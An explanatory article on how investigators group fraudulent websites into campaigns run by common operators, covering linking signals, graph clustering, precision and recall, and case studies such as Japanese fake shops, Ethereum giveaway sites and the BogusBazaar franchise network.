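# Tracing AI-generated scam websites to common operators

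## How separate websites are grouped into one campaign

A scam campaign is a set of fraudulent websites that one person or group runs together. The sites may be shops that take payment and send nothing, copies of a bank's login page, or trading platforms that show customers fake profits. Domain names are cheap and blocklists catch many scam sites quickly, so operators keep opening new ones, often under unrelated names. Police, security companies and academic researchers try to link the sites through features they share, such as a server, a page design, a phone number or an account that receives the money.

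Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text and code from a written request, now write some of these sites. This matters for grouping sites because investigators compare their wording and code, among other features.

The operator is the person or group that runs the sites and receives the money. Closing one site does little harm to an operator with hundreds of others. Once the sites have been linked, a registrar can suspend all the domains at once, a payment company can freeze the accounts behind them, and a public warning can cover sites that nobody has reported yet. Prosecutors need the grouping too, because a $60 theft is a minor case unless it is one of ten thousand by the same operator.

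A case from Japan shows how grouping can help block scams. In February 2025, the country's Consumer Affairs Agency warned about a refund scam and named four sites. A fake shop would tell a customer that the goods were out of stock and send a payment-app code for the refund, but the code sent the customer's money to the shop. Losses from the scam had passed 680 million yen in about 5,500 cases. Shimamura, Matsugaya and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Black-Hat SEO Based Fake E-Commerce Scam Groups*, looked for the four sites in a collection of fake shops they had already sorted into groups. They found two of the sites, and found different shops on the domains of the other two. All four domains belonged to two groups, which held 28,136 domains in total. If the groups were right, anyone trying to block the scam could check all of those domains instead of only four.

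Attribution, or working out who runs a site, is a separate task from detecting that the site is a scam. A page that promises to double any cryptocurrency sent to it is a scam whoever runs it, but similar pages may have unrelated operators because strangers can copy the idea. Finding the same visitor-statistics account number on two scam sites suggests that one person reads the statistics for both, although the number itself is not evidence of fraud. In *Tracing Cryptocurrency Scams*, Phillips and Wilder (2020) treated the tasks separately. They used the text of the pages to sort sites into types of scam, and used hosting, registration and analytics data to decide which sites had a common operator.

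### The procedure

Investigators collect sites, extract features from them, link the sites with matching features, and identify the groups that these links form. The Japanese study illustrates these steps well because the program it used is public.

The Japan Cybercrime Control Center collected 692,865 fake shops on 105,286 domains between May 2022 and December 2024. The operators had broken into ordinary websites and planted pages there to attract people searching for products. Such pages usually use cloaking, which means showing the scam to likely victims and something harmless to everyone else, so the center's software imitated both a search engine and a shopper.

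A program then extracted 13,456 email addresses from the shops, along with 4,958 account numbers for the visitor-statistics service 51.la and the addresses of 36 servers running Matomo, statistics software that site owners can install themselves.

To link the shops, Shimamura and colleagues drew a graph in which every domain, email address, account number and Matomo server is a point. A line joins each domain to the email addresses, account numbers and servers found on it, so two shops with the same email address are two steps apart. The program starts at any point, adds every point joined to it, then every point joined to those, and stops when it finds no new ones. The result is a connected component, a group in which every member can be reached from every other by following the lines. The program then repeats the search from a point not yet in a group, and it found 1,118 components in total.

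Exact matching works for email addresses, but comparing page text requires a measure of similarity and a cut-off, both of which are judgement calls. Phillips and Wilder turned each page into a list of word weights, with rare words weighted more heavily. They then ran DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups pages where enough of them lie close together and leaves isolated pages ungrouped. They had to remove numbers first, because countdown timers made otherwise identical pages look different.

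A linking signal is any feature that an investigator uses to group separate websites into one campaign. These signals fall into types, and each type has its own innocent explanation for why two websites might match.

| Signal | How an investigator obtains it | Why unrelated sites may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration records: registrar, date, registrant's email and country | Look up the domain in WHOIS, the public registration database | Many scammers use the same cheap registrars |
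| IP addresses and certificates | Look up the site's address, connect, and save the certificate with which the server proves its name | Hosting companies put many customers on one address |
| Analytics identifiers | Read the page's source code or record the requests it makes | A copied page may still contain its first owner's identifier |
| Page structure and images | Save the code and a screenshot, then compare them | Operators buy or copy the same template, a page design reused with small changes |
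| Text | Extract the visible words and measure the overlap | Scammers copy one another and the real companies they imitate |
| Contact details | Search the page for patterns that look like emails or phone numbers | The details may belong to a real business |
| Payment rails, the routes by which money reaches the operator | Copy the cryptocurrency address, or start a purchase and note the merchant ID, the processor's identifier for the receiving account | Exchanges and payment agents serve many customers |

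No single type of signal covers every site. For instance, only 17.7% of the 7,000 cryptocurrency scam sites that Phillips and Wilder examined had a Google Analytics identifier. Investigators therefore combine several signals, but each one they add creates another way to link unrelated sites by mistake.

### Six sites

Suppose one operator runs scam sites A, B and C, and another runs D, E and F, but the investigator does not know this. A and B list the same email address, and B and C use the same analytics identifier. D and E ask for payment to the same Bitcoin address, and E and F give the same phone number. An exact-match graph, which links sites that share an identical identifier, has two connected components, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, which match the two operators. A and C are in the same component, despite having no identifier in common, because each is linked to B.

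The investigator then also links sites that share an IP address. C and D both use a content delivery network, a service such as Cloudflare that sits between visitors and a site's server and hides the server's address. Both happen to show the same network address, so a line now connects them and all six sites form one group. This is a false merge, which puts different operators' sites in one campaign.

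The opposite error is a false split, which divides one operator's sites among several campaigns. If the network address is again left out and the second operator puts a new phone number on F, F no longer matches any other site and drops out of its group.

Pairs of sites give a way to score these errors. Pairwise precision is the share of the pairs an investigator has put together that truly belong together. Pairwise recall is the share of the pairs that truly belong together that the investigator has put together. With P for the set of predicted pairs and T for the set of true pairs:

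precision = |P ∩ T| / |P|  recall = |P ∩ T| / |T|

Each operator has three sites and so three pairs, which makes six true pairs in all.

| Grouping | Predicted pairs | Correct pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} {D, E, F} | 6 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| {A, B, C, D, E, F} | 15 | 6 | 40% | 100% |
| {A, B, C} {D, E} {F} | 4 | 4 | 100% | 67% |

False merges lower precision and false splits lower recall. Both scores have a known bias toward large groups, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of sites. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) gives the example of 100 records, which make 4,950 pairs in a single group but only 50 in groups of two. One bad large group can therefore outweigh all the other groups in the scores. The paper corrects for this by picking one reference member in each group and comparing the others only with it, so that a misplaced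 record counts as one error whatever the size of its group.

The false merge of the six sites can be fixed by discounting features that many sites share. Sharing has to be measured across the wider web, because among the six, the network address and the email address each appear on two sites and so look equally rare. Starov, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Betrayed by Your Dashboard*, met the same problem when they grouped malicious sites by analytics identifier. When a hosting company suspends a customer, it may put up an error page containing the company's own identifier, which makes all the suspended sites seem to have one owner. The researchers looked up each identifier in search engines for page code and ignored any that appeared on more than 500 domains, a cut-off they had found by trial.

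Nearly all websites share their IP addresses with others, so a shared address is weak evidence that two sites have the same operator. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues found in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* that in February 2025 only 0.2% of .com, .net and .org domains had an address to themselves. A single address at the website builder Squarespace served almost 9.8 million live domains. Cloudflare assigns addresses from a shared pool and offers dedicated ones only to its Enterprise customers. In 2022 Austrian courts ordered internet providers to block a few websites by their server addresses. The addresses belonged to Cloudflare, and the public lost access to thousands of unrelated sites.

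Discounting does not catch every error, because a rare feature can also link the wrong sites. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), on deciding which records describe the same thing, reports single weak links that joined hundreds of unrelated records into one group. Shimamura and colleagues suspected that this had happened in their own result, where the two largest components held 73% of all the domains. They removed email addresses and 51.la accounts one at a time to see whether a component split. The largest broke into 28 pieces of at least 200 domains each. After dropping the smaller groups, they were left with 17. They did not try removing Matomo servers because they assumed that different operators would not share one, so the 17 groups depend on that assumption.

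### The June 2026 graph of scam reports

*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to 102,054 victim reports made to the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker, a public American website, from February 2024 to October 2025. It linked two reports if they mentioned the same IP address, domain, email address or phone number. The largest group of reports linked directly or through other reports contained 3,809 reports, with $559,666 in losses. These reports shared 494 domains, 209 IP addresses, 665 email addresses and 1,116 phone numbers.

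The paper puts this component at more than 10% of all incidents, but that figure applies only to the 37,197 reports used in the domain analysis. The component accounts for 3.7% of the full 102,054 reports.

The component may not be a single operation. It covers all 18 types of scam in the study, from sextortion and fake charities to car warranties and unpaid trial work. Large criminal groups do run several kinds of fraud at once, and some of the 3,809 reports surely belong together, but it would be remarkable for one operation to run all 18 types. A few bad links in the graph would produce the same component even if no such operation existed.

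There is direct evidence of bad links in another component, the fifth largest, whose 287 reports the paper's case study describes as an international counterfeit-shopping campaign. Two of the IP addresses that link these reports, 23.227.38.65 and 23.227.38.32, belong to Shopify, a company that hosts online shops for anyone who pays. Shopify's *Contacting your third-party domain provider for assistance* gives 23.227.38.65 as the address to which any shop with its own domain should point. The other address appeared in an older Shopify mailing to customers, including the staff of Wikipedia's merchandise shop, and a copy survives in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update DNS for the Wikipedia store, before May 31*. Two counterfeit shops on these addresses therefore share a hosting company, which a great many honest shops also use. The case study does contain one better link, an email address that connects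 a domain on Alibaba's servers to storefronts on Shopify, but it links only the shops that used that email address.

Complaints add another difficulty because victims supply the identifiers. In the paper's sample complaint, someone trying to trace a parcel with the US Postal Service ended up paying $65 for an unwanted subscription. The complaint lists the contact details of JustAnswer, a commercial question-and-answer service. The graph would link it to every other complaint with the same details, whatever had happened to the people who wrote them.

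Ma and colleagues call each component a "potential" campaign when they explain the method, but drop the word "potential" when they report the finding. They report no check against known operators and no test of whether the big component stays connected without its shared hosting addresses. Until someone runs that test, the component is best treated as a false merge with some real campaigns inside it. Pairwise scores give large groups more weight, and this component accounts for about 95% of all the pairs in the five largest groups. If it is a false merge, the precision of the whole graph is poor however good the smaller groups are.

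*Infrastructure Patterns in Toll Scam Domains* (2025) examined 67,907 domains behind fake demands for unpaid road tolls, grouped them by registration habits, and concluded that almost all belonged to "a single operational ecosystem". That conclusion goes further than the grouping supports. The paper used k-means, an algorithm that assigns every item to one of a fixed number of groups, so no domain could be left out as unrelated. Domains in the same group had similar registration habits, but this could be because one operator registered them or because many operators shopped for the cheapest registrar.

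### Where a check could come from

To measure precision and recall, an investigator needs to know which sites actually belong together, and this information is rarely available. Operators do not publish lists of their sites, the sites disappear within weeks, and the companies with the best records keep them private.

A payment processor knows who opened a merchant account and which shops send money to it. A seized server may hold the operator's own list of sites. Court cases can reveal the same information and name the operator, but usually years later and only for operators who were caught.

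In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) used seized records to test Chainalysis, a company that sells tools for working out who owns a cryptocurrency address. The records came from three illicit services that police had shut down: the dark-web markets Hansa and Wall Street Market, and BestMixer, which hid the origin of its customers' coins. Chainalysis seldom named the wrong owner, with under 0.5% false positives, but it sometimes missed most of the addresses, capturing between 24.54% and 94.85% of what the records contained. These services handled large flows of money, and nobody has run a comparable test on a big collection of scam websites.

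Without such records, many researchers would rather split one campaign by mistake than merge two separate ones. *The Devil Behind the Mirror* (2024) groups dark-web sites by Bitcoin address, then by email address, then by domain information. It leaves out the usual techniques for guessing which other addresses a wallet owner controls, because those can add false links. This cautious approach misses more real links, particularly where operators change their details often. One scammer in *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams, gave out cryptocurrency addresses that were valid for 30 minutes.

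### Operators and their suppliers

A correct link between sites may lead to a shared supplier rather than a common operator. Scammers buy much of what they use, and a supplier's traces turn up on all its customers' sites.

Servers run by different criminals can share a computer name because they came from the same supplier. Microsoft's *Inside RedVDS* (2026) describes a company that rented Windows servers to criminals. It made them all from one master copy, so every server that Microsoft identified had the same computer name, WIN-BUNS25TD77. An investigator who treated that name as the mark of a single operator would have wrongly grouped all the customers into one gang. Legitimate products can also produce repeated names. In *Malicious use of virtual machine infrastructure*, the security company Sophos traced another set of them to ready-made Windows copies in a legitimate server-management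 product. When its researchers rented a server themselves, it came with a name of the same kind.

Phishing kit sellers supply ready-made packages of files for setting up sites that steal credentials. Two sites built from one kit can match almost line for line even if their operators have never met. A shared analytics identifier can mislead in the same way. According to Akamai's *Phishing Detection via Analytic Networks*, the identifier on a phishing page may have been copied along with code from the real company's site, or the kit's developer may have added it to track victims through the pages. In one campaign against LinkedIn users, each domain had a different variation of the kit's code, and Akamai found them all through the shared identifier. This makes the identifier excellent for detection, but its value for attribution depends on who put it there.

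Franchisees are harder to classify. A franchisee runs a batch of sites day to day using software, servers and perhaps payment accounts from a central group, and splits the takings with that group. The sites of ten franchisees may share everything an outsider can see. Whether they count as one campaign or ten depends on where the money goes, which is one reason payment records are so useful.

LLMs could cause two opposite kinds of grouping error. An operator who can generate new wording, layout and code for every site no longer needs a template, so the similarities that used to connect the sites disappear. This would cause more false splits and lower recall. Unrelated operators may also ask the same model for the same kind of fake shop and receive pages with the same phrases and structure, which would cause more false merges and lower precision. If both happened at once, comparing text or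 code would group scam sites by the model that wrote them rather than by operator.

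## Copied Ethereum giveaway sites in 2020

Before language models, the easy way to open a new scam site was to copy an old one, by hand or with a script. The copies looked alike, so researchers could group them. In *Spamscatter* (2007), Anderson, Fleizach and colleagues followed the links in junk email and sorted the pages they led to by appearance.

The researchers collected email from a domain with no real users, so every message was spam. In one week in late 2006 the domain received 1,087,711 messages, and 319,700 of them contained links. The links led to 36,390 distinct web addresses on 7,029 servers. Comparing the text of the pages worked badly because many scams put their words inside images or loaded them with scripts, so the researchers had a program take a screenshot of each page.

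They compared the pictures with a method they called image shingling. The program cuts each picture into squares of 40 by 40 pixels and computes a hash of each square, a short code that is the same for identical squares and almost always different otherwise. It sorts the codes from all the pictures into one list, which puts identical codes next to each other, and counts how many squares each pair of pictures has in common. Two pictures go into the same group if at least 70% of their squares match. Pictures of a shop that features a different product on each visit still match, since the rest of the page stays the same.

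Anderson and colleagues chose the 70% threshold by testing every threshold, in steps of 1%, on one day's pictures. The number of groups levelled off at about 70%, and the groups looked right when they checked them by eye. They also noted that a scammer could beat the method by shifting the background colour slightly on each visit, though nobody in their data was doing this. Changing even one pixel changes a square's hash, so no squares would match.

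The pictures fell into 2,334 groups, which the researchers called scams, although some were probably legal businesses that advertised through spam. Most scams (84%) used a single domain, but one watch seller used 3,029 domains on three servers. Some scams (38%) shared a server with at least one other, and one server hosted 22. Either the same people ran several scams on a shared server or somebody rented it to several scammers, and pictures of the pages aren't enough to tell which.

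### Sorting 7,000 sites by their words

Phillips and Wilder, who worked at the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic, grouped sites by ownership as well as by content. They started from CryptoScamDB, a public list of reported scams. Most of the listed sites had already gone offline, so they looked for saved copies on urlscan.io, a free service that keeps snapshots of websites, and found 4,139. Urlscan.io also reports similar sites, which added another 2,861. Because 41% of the 7,000 sites were included because they resembled others, the collection probably overstates how alike scam sites were.

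Some of the sites were phishing pages that imitated a cryptocurrency wallet or exchange to steal logins. Others were advance-fee scams, mostly fake giveaways in which a celebrity or exchange promised to send back more cryptocurrency than the visitor paid in. Many of the early ones asked for Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network.

The grouping algorithm, DBSCAN, needs a search radius and a minimum number of pages. Phillips and Wilder left the minimum at the default of five. DBSCAN starts a group when it finds at least five pages within the radius of a page. If another page in the group also has at least five pages within its radius, DBSCAN adds those too, and it continues until there are no more pages to add. Pages that don't end up in any group are outliers.

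The radius matters most because too small a value splits copies of one design into separate groups and too large a value merges different designs. To choose it, Phillips and Wilder measured each page's distance from its nearest neighbours and plotted the sorted distances. Such a curve stays low for pages with near-copies and climbs steeply for pages without them. They set the radius at the sharpest bend but do not report its value.

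They deleted the payment addresses before comparing the text, since two copies of the same page may list different addresses. This is sensible for finding shared designs, but it also removes the part of the page that differs most between operators.

The text fell into 171 types. The largest by far was a celebrity or exchange giveaway with 1,359 sites, each with a payment address, a QR code and an invented list of people who had already been paid. The five largest giveaway types had 1,560 sites in total, so 87% of those sites used one design. The share of pages in the largest group of near-identical pages measures homogeneity, and 87% gives a baseline from before chatbots. This baseline overstates homogeneity because it leaves out the smaller giveaway designs and every page too unusual to join a group.

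Sites of the main type, and of a variant with added instructions, loaded the same animated spinner from the same image host. Phillips and Wilder searched for that file and found about 10,000 possible scam sites. Searching for the spinner is a very good way to find more copies, but it cannot identify an operator, because anyone who copied the page would also copy the link to the spinner.

### Sorting the giveaway sites by ownership

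For the second grouping, Phillips and Wilder ran DBSCAN again on the 1,560 giveaway sites without using the sites' text. They used six features: the Google Analytics identifier, the registrant's country, the registrar, the IP address, and the two halves of the registrant's email address. Splitting the email address catches an operator who opens a new mailbox for every site but always uses the same provider.

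These features are names, not quantities, so the program gives every registrar, country and address its own yes-or-no column. Two sites either match on a feature or do not, and even nearly identical IP addresses count as a mismatch. The usual straight-line distance between two sites that differ on *k* features is √(2*k*), which is 1.41 for one mismatch, 2 for two and 2.45 for three. The search radius therefore sets how many mismatches are allowed between neighbours. Without its value, a reader cannot tell whether neighbouring sites agreed on five features or only three. Phillips and Wilder mention no weighting either, so a shared registrar apparently counted for as much as a shared analytics identifier.

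They found 25 campaigns with an average of 17 sites. They describe the two largest in some detail.

| | Campaign K | Campaign N |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 69 | 43 |
| Hosting | Moldova: 51 sites on one IP address, 18 on a similar one | Russia: all in one block of neighbouring addresses |
| Domains registered | June to August 2018 | Across 2018 and 2019 |
| Registrant's email | Not described | Many sites share one |
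| Giveaway types | One | Three |

Nearly everyone was copying, and a page's appearance did not reliably show who controlled it. All of campaign K's sites were of the giant giveaway type, while campaign N ran that type and two others. Grouping sites by content would have put K's sites with some of N's and split the rest of N's between two more groups. Like N, 29% of the campaigns ran more than one type of giveaway.

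The evidence for N is firmer than the evidence for K. A shared registrant email is hard to explain without a common operator, whereas K's 51 sites on one IP address might only have shared a hosting company. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a news site about computer crime, described such a case, in which hundreds of "double your crypto" domains sat on one IP address belonging to Cryptohost. The company advertised "bulletproof" hosting on a hacking forum, meaning that it would ignore complaints about its customers. Several dozen of the domains also listed the same registrant name, email and phone number. These details did not identify the operator and were probably invented, but they were evidence of a common operator that the shared host could not provide.

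The domain names are further evidence for K. All 69 contained "eth" or "ethereum", although the algorithm did not use names. Such names were common at the time, and 87% of the domains registered for the main giveaway type between March and July 2018 contained one of those words. Even so, 69 names drawn independently at that rate would all contain one only about once in 15,000 tries. K was not a random handful of giveaway sites, although it is still a guess that a single buyer bought the domains in bulk.

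### The sites that joined no campaign

Twenty-five campaigns of 17 sites account for about 425 of the 1,560 sites, leaving some 1,135. Phillips and Wilder do not say what happened to the rest, but their description of DBSCAN suggests that the algorithm probably marked them as outliers. Some would have been one-off scams. Others would have belonged to operators who had too few sites to reach the minimum of five, or who changed their details too often for their sites to match.

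So the percentages describe campaigns made up of roughly a quarter of the giveaway sites, probably run by the operators with the most consistent habits. Phillips and Wilder also report that 29% of campaigns ran several types, 54% used only American IP addresses and 25% had repeated Google Analytics identifiers. No whole number of campaigns out of 25 gives any of these percentages, but 7, 13 and 6 out of 24 give all three, so one campaign seems to be missing from the count without explanation.

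### Whether several campaigns had one operator

Phillips and Wilder thought 25 campaigns was too many. They suspected false splits, in which an operator who had changed hosts or registrars was counted as two or more campaigns. Of the payments that arrived after a domain's registration, 55% came in the first week and 91% within 30 days. An operator who wanted steady income therefore had to keep registering new domains, and each one was a chance to change hosts or registrars.

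They tested the idea with payment records, which they had not used for the grouping. First they removed addresses that seemed to belong to exchanges, whose many customers would otherwise look like one person. Then they checked which campaigns received money at addresses that appeared to have the same owner. This linked eight of the 25 campaigns, directly or through one another. If the wallet data are right, those eight had a single operator, and there were at most 18 operators in total.

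This is good evidence that false splits happened, but weaker evidence for the explanation. Phillips and Wilder give no dates for the eight campaigns, so one operator may have moved from host to host or may have run several set-ups at once. Partners who paid into a common wallet would also produce the same result. The test also doesn't show that the other 17 campaigns were separate, because the researchers could extract an Ethereum address from the landing pages of only 39% of the 7,000 sites, and a Bitcoin address from 18%.

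*Double and Nothing* (Li, Yepuri and Nikiforakis, 2023) supports the same conclusion with a larger collection of 10,079 giveaway pages on 3,863 domains. The researchers found the pages in the first half of 2022 by watching public logs of new website certificates, then linked domains that shared a registrant email or wallet. One resulting campaign covered 835 domains, 46 email addresses and 395 wallets. Grouping those domains by email alone would have suggested dozens of small operators. However, as with any connected component, a single misleading email or wallet could have joined two large campaigns.

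Hosting data would have done little to link these sites to common operators. Cloudflare proxied about 45% of the domains whose host Li and colleagues identified, and only 15% of the IP addresses served more than one giveaway domain.

### Analytics identifiers as a linking signal

The code that Google gives site owners for visitor statistics contains an identifier for the account that each visit is credited to. For years, these identifiers had the form UA-12345678-1, where the long number identified the account and the last number identified a project within it. According to Starov and colleagues, an account could have up to 100 identifiers. Investigators could link two sites by a shared account number even if the full identifiers differed.

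A shared analytics identifier is a strong signal of a common operator because scammers have a reason to keep using it. A single analytics account lets someone with forty sites see all their traffic in one place. Starov and colleagues found one identifier on fake-survey pages over a span of at least 764 days. They also identified 59 operators who had hidden their registration details on one domain but left them public on another with the same identifier.

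Few scam sites have an analytics identifier, however, and the share was even lower in other collections than in Phillips and Wilder's. Akamai found identifiers on 874 of 28,906 phishing domains (3%) in 2019. Li and colleagues counted only 399 analytics scripts across their 10,079 giveaway pages.

Operators also differ in how many accounts they open. In the Japanese fake-shop data, Shimamura and colleagues found one group with 2,291 identifiers from the statistics service 51.la on 11,822 domains, and another with 23 on 16,314 domains. Grouping sites only by shared identifiers would have split the first group into hundreds of smaller groups.

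Copying a page also copies its identifiers, so the repeated identifiers in a quarter of the campaigns Phillips and Wilder identified are weaker evidence of a common operator than they seem. They also can't independently confirm the campaigns, because the identifier was one of the six features used to group the sites.

Google retired the UA- identifier format on 1 July 2023. Investigators worried that old connections between sites would disappear as owners removed the old code, but Silverman reported in *What the rollout of Google Analytics 4 means for website investigations* (2023) that they could still connect sites through an analytics identifier.

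Giveaway scammers were still leaving that trail in 2026. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) began with 60 suspect domains that shared a Google tag, many of them imitating Elon Musk or Donald Trump. The company, which sells data about domains, expanded the set to about 250 and attributed them all to one actor. The tag covers at most a quarter of that total. DomainTools linked a second set of sites, which sold fake tokens, to the first through a shared Ethereum wallet and similar registration habits. The wallet is good evidence for the sites that used it, but registration habits are much weaker evidence, and DomainTools does not report how many of the remaining 190 or so domains depend on each.

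## BogusBazaar and other fake shops on shared servers

A fake shop takes more work to build than a giveaway page because it needs a product catalogue, a checkout and a way to take cards. Scammers can avoid most of that work if someone else supplies the software and servers. *BogusBazaar* (Marx, 2024) describes a network in which a central team supplied both to many people who ran shops. Matthias Marx is a researcher at Security Research Labs, the German security consultancy that named the network.

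BogusBazaar had used more than 75,000 domains, of which about 22,500 were active in April 2024. It had handled over a million orders since 2021, worth about $50 million. Shoppers lost less than that at the checkout because some payments failed, but criminals may also have charged the stolen cards later, so the total amount stolen is uncertain. About 476,000 people had entered their card details, according to The Irish Times' *Fake online shops scam* (2024), a reprint of an investigation by the Guardian, Die Zeit and Le Monde.

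Marx found the network because several suspicious shops had the same configuration file for Git, which programmers use to store code and track changes to it. According to heise online's *38C3*, which covers a talk Marx gave in December 2024, the file led to the shops' source code. Marx used a security hole in that code to get into the network's own systems. Data from inside a network is better evidence that its shops belong together than almost any signal visible from outside.

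### From expired domain to checkout

BogusBazaar mostly used domains that their owners had let expire, and preferred those with a good reputation at Google. It appears to have had a database of 2.7 million such domains, which it tested to find the best. One had belonged to the owner of a German glass-bead factory, who then got calls almost every day from shoppers asking where their Lacoste clothes were. Archived copies of the old site still showed who had owned it. An investigator could make the same mistake as the shoppers, because an expired domain's older records describe someone who has no part in the scam.

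The network built its shops semi-automatically with WordPress, a program for making websites, and WooCommerce, a WordPress add-on for selling things. Each shop got its own name and logo, and employees on a monthly salary loaded the product data.

The payment pages ran on separate infrastructure, so if a payment company blocked one, the network could swap in another without changing the shop. Some pages only collected card details, while others took real payments through PayPal, Stripe or card processors for goods that rarely arrived. Some shoppers first entered their card details in a fake form, which stored the details and showed an error message, and then reached a working payment page.

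A typical server held about 200 shops, and a few held more than 500. Cloudflare hid the servers' IP addresses. Even the true addresses might not have shown which shops shared a server, since many servers had more than a hundred addresses each. If 200 shops were spread evenly over a hundred addresses, each address would have only two shops.

Marx exposed the network in May 2024, and by late December it had stopped using expired domains. Anyone who linked shops by their use of expired domains would have split the network in two. By that time, Marx's list of known shops had about 15,900 domains, almost 11,600 of them ending in .store. Of the shops that heise online could still reach, 98.6% used Cloudflare. The article does not explain how Marx linked the new domains to the old ones.

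### Who counts as the operator in a franchise

The people who ran BogusBazaar's shops may not have been the ones who received the money. Marx describes a core team that wrote the software, set up the servers and appears to have run only a few shops itself. Franchisees ran the rest from day to day. Judging by the logs, at least 210 users had accessed the system since 2015. This figure can't be treated as the number of franchisees, because one franchisee may have had several accounts and some accounts presumably belonged to the core team.

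The accuracy of a grouping depends heavily on who counts as the operator. Suppose 210 franchisees each ran about 357 of the 75,000 domains, and an investigator put all the domains into one campaign. If the core team is the operator, the pairwise precision is 100%. If each franchisee is an operator, the precision falls to about 0.5%, because only about 1 in 210 pairs of domains would share a franchisee.

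Most of the signals that an outsider can see lead to the core team.

| What two shops share | Whom it points to | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Git configuration file or custom plugin | The core team, which wrote the code | Shops of different franchisees may match |
| Server | The core team, which set it up | Marx does not report whether each server had one franchisee or several |
| Email address or analytics identifier | A franchisee, if franchisees choose their own | It may come with the core team's template |
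| Login account on the shop system | A franchisee | Visible only from inside the network |
| Account that receives payments | Whoever collects the money | Marx does not report who held these accounts |

Shared working habits can mislead in the same way as shared code. heise online's *BogusBazaar* reports that the data included manuals with screenshots explaining how to set up a shop. Two franchisees who followed the same manual would build similar shops even if they had never met.

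Internal documents gave clues about who profited. They included payroll records, contract templates that named a company in the Chinese city of Fuzhou, and a spreadsheet of dividends. The spreadsheet listed 2.41 million yuan (almost £266,000) for at least four shareholders of an unnamed company in the first ten months of 2022. Reporters could not say what connection the Fuzhou company had to the network.

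The core team is the better target for closing the shops, because every franchisee depends on its software. Freezing the proceeds or prosecuting a particular theft requires knowing who ran the shop and who got the money. Investigators can sometimes learn who got the money from merchant accounts.

### Fake shops behind hacked websites in Japan

Shimamura and colleagues had no internal records for the Japanese fake shops, so they had to group them using external evidence. Shoppers reached these shops through hacked websites. Malware on those websites gave visiting search engines a list of invented product pages, which then appeared in search results as if they belonged to the hacked sites. Criminals were still using the method in 2026. Recorded Future's *The Purchase Scam Tactic Headed for the World Cup* notes that the scam domains never appear in the search results, which probably hides them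 from people who monitor those results for fraud.

The hacked sites could in theory help link shops to each other, since two shops that get visitors from the same hacked site probably have something in common. Shimamura and colleagues used them only to find shops. Many hacked sites led to just one to three shop domains, too few to form useful groups.

The 17 final groups contain about 72,000 of the 105,286 domains and range in size from 260 to 16,314 domains. The five largest used very different statistics tools.

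| Group | Domains | Email addresses | 51.la accounts | Matomo servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2-1 | 16,314 | 4,403 | 23 | 5 |
| G2-2 | 12,498 | 819 | 0 | 5 |
| G1-1 | 11,822 | 2,345 | 2,291 | 0 |
| G1-2 | 8,262 | 336 | 0 | 0 |
| G2-3 | 5,372 | 469 | 0 | 0 |

Shimamura and colleagues consider Matomo servers a better signal than 51.la accounts for recognising new shops, because there are few of these servers and an operator would find them inconvenient to replace. Group G1-1 kept adding 51.la accounts, so any list of them would soon be incomplete.

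Six or seven of the 17 groups used neither tool (the paper's tables disagree about one of them), so only shared email addresses link the sites in those groups. The researchers warn that scammers may have copied contact details from real businesses. Two unrelated scammers could copy the same address, so a shared address is weaker evidence of a common operator than it appears.

Some evidence suggests that 17 is too many. G2-1 and G3-1, a smaller group of 1,828 domains, both sent visitor data to a Matomo server on the same domain. Shimamura and colleagues believed that the components these groups came from were closely related or had the same operator, but they found no shared email address or 51.la account to confirm it and left them separate. Leaving them separate seems inconsistent with their assumption that different operators would not share a Matomo server.

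The researchers cut components apart at single weak links to fix false merges, but this may also have caused false splits. Some groups from the largest component shrank in May 2023, and another group appeared the next month, apparently to replace them. An operator who changed email addresses and statistics accounts during such a move might leave only one weak link between the old shops and the new ones, and the researchers removed such links.

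Of the four shops in the consumer agency's refund-scam warning, two belonged to G2-1 and two to G1-1. An earlier study by the same team had connected three of them to families of malware on hacked sites. It linked both G2-1 shops to one family and one G1-1 shop to another, as expected if the groups are correct. But three shops is a very small sample, and this check is only partly independent because the earlier study also relied on email addresses and Matomo servers.

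The smaller groups that the researchers set aside had 1,282 accounts on 51.la in total but only three Matomo servers. Shimamura and colleagues suspected that these groups used a common tool or manual. If so, a preference for 51.la is evidence of a shared supplier but little evidence of who runs the shops.

Grouping also depends on which shops the researchers collect. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Karasawa, Takeshige and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, tested a program that looked for fake shops with six fixed search phrases. It found no new websites after the first two rounds. Another version, which took new search phrases from pages it had judged fake, reached about 7.6 times as many websites. Some of that gain presumably came from running more searches, since it used 20 new phrases a round. Poor collection can also produce false splits, because a missed shop may be the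 only one that connects two halves of a campaign.

### Networks found in 2026

CTM360, which sells protection against online impersonation, described a campaign it calls FraudWear in an article for The Hacker News (2026). The company counted more than 30,000 domains that imitated over 350 fashion brands, with about 8,000 active at any time and at least 50 new ones a day. CTM360 calls the campaign coordinated, but the article gives no identifier that the shops share. The methods it describes are cheap domain endings, names that resemble real brands, social media adverts and throwaway domains between the shop and the payment page. Many unrelated scammers use all of these methods, so the article gives little evidence that one operator runs all the domains.

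Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* (2026) gives more specific evidence. The shops' browser tabs had the same title, "Unrivaled selection only for you", and their pages were variations on two basic designs. All the domains pointed to 36 IP addresses, an average of more than 550 domains per address. Malwarebytes, which sells security software, concluded that this was a franchise like BogusBazaar.

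However, all the shops ran on Sellvia, a legitimate American company that supplies ready-made online shops with designs, product catalogues and payment processing. Unrelated Sellvia customers could easily have the same design and product photos, and perhaps the same tab title and server. Malwarebytes argues that honest retailers are not usually packed onto so few addresses, but website builders such as Squarespace normally host their customers this way. Malwarebytes does not report checking whether honest Sellvia shops use the same 36 addresses. Without that check, the evidence fits many separate Sellvia customers about as well as it fits a single network.

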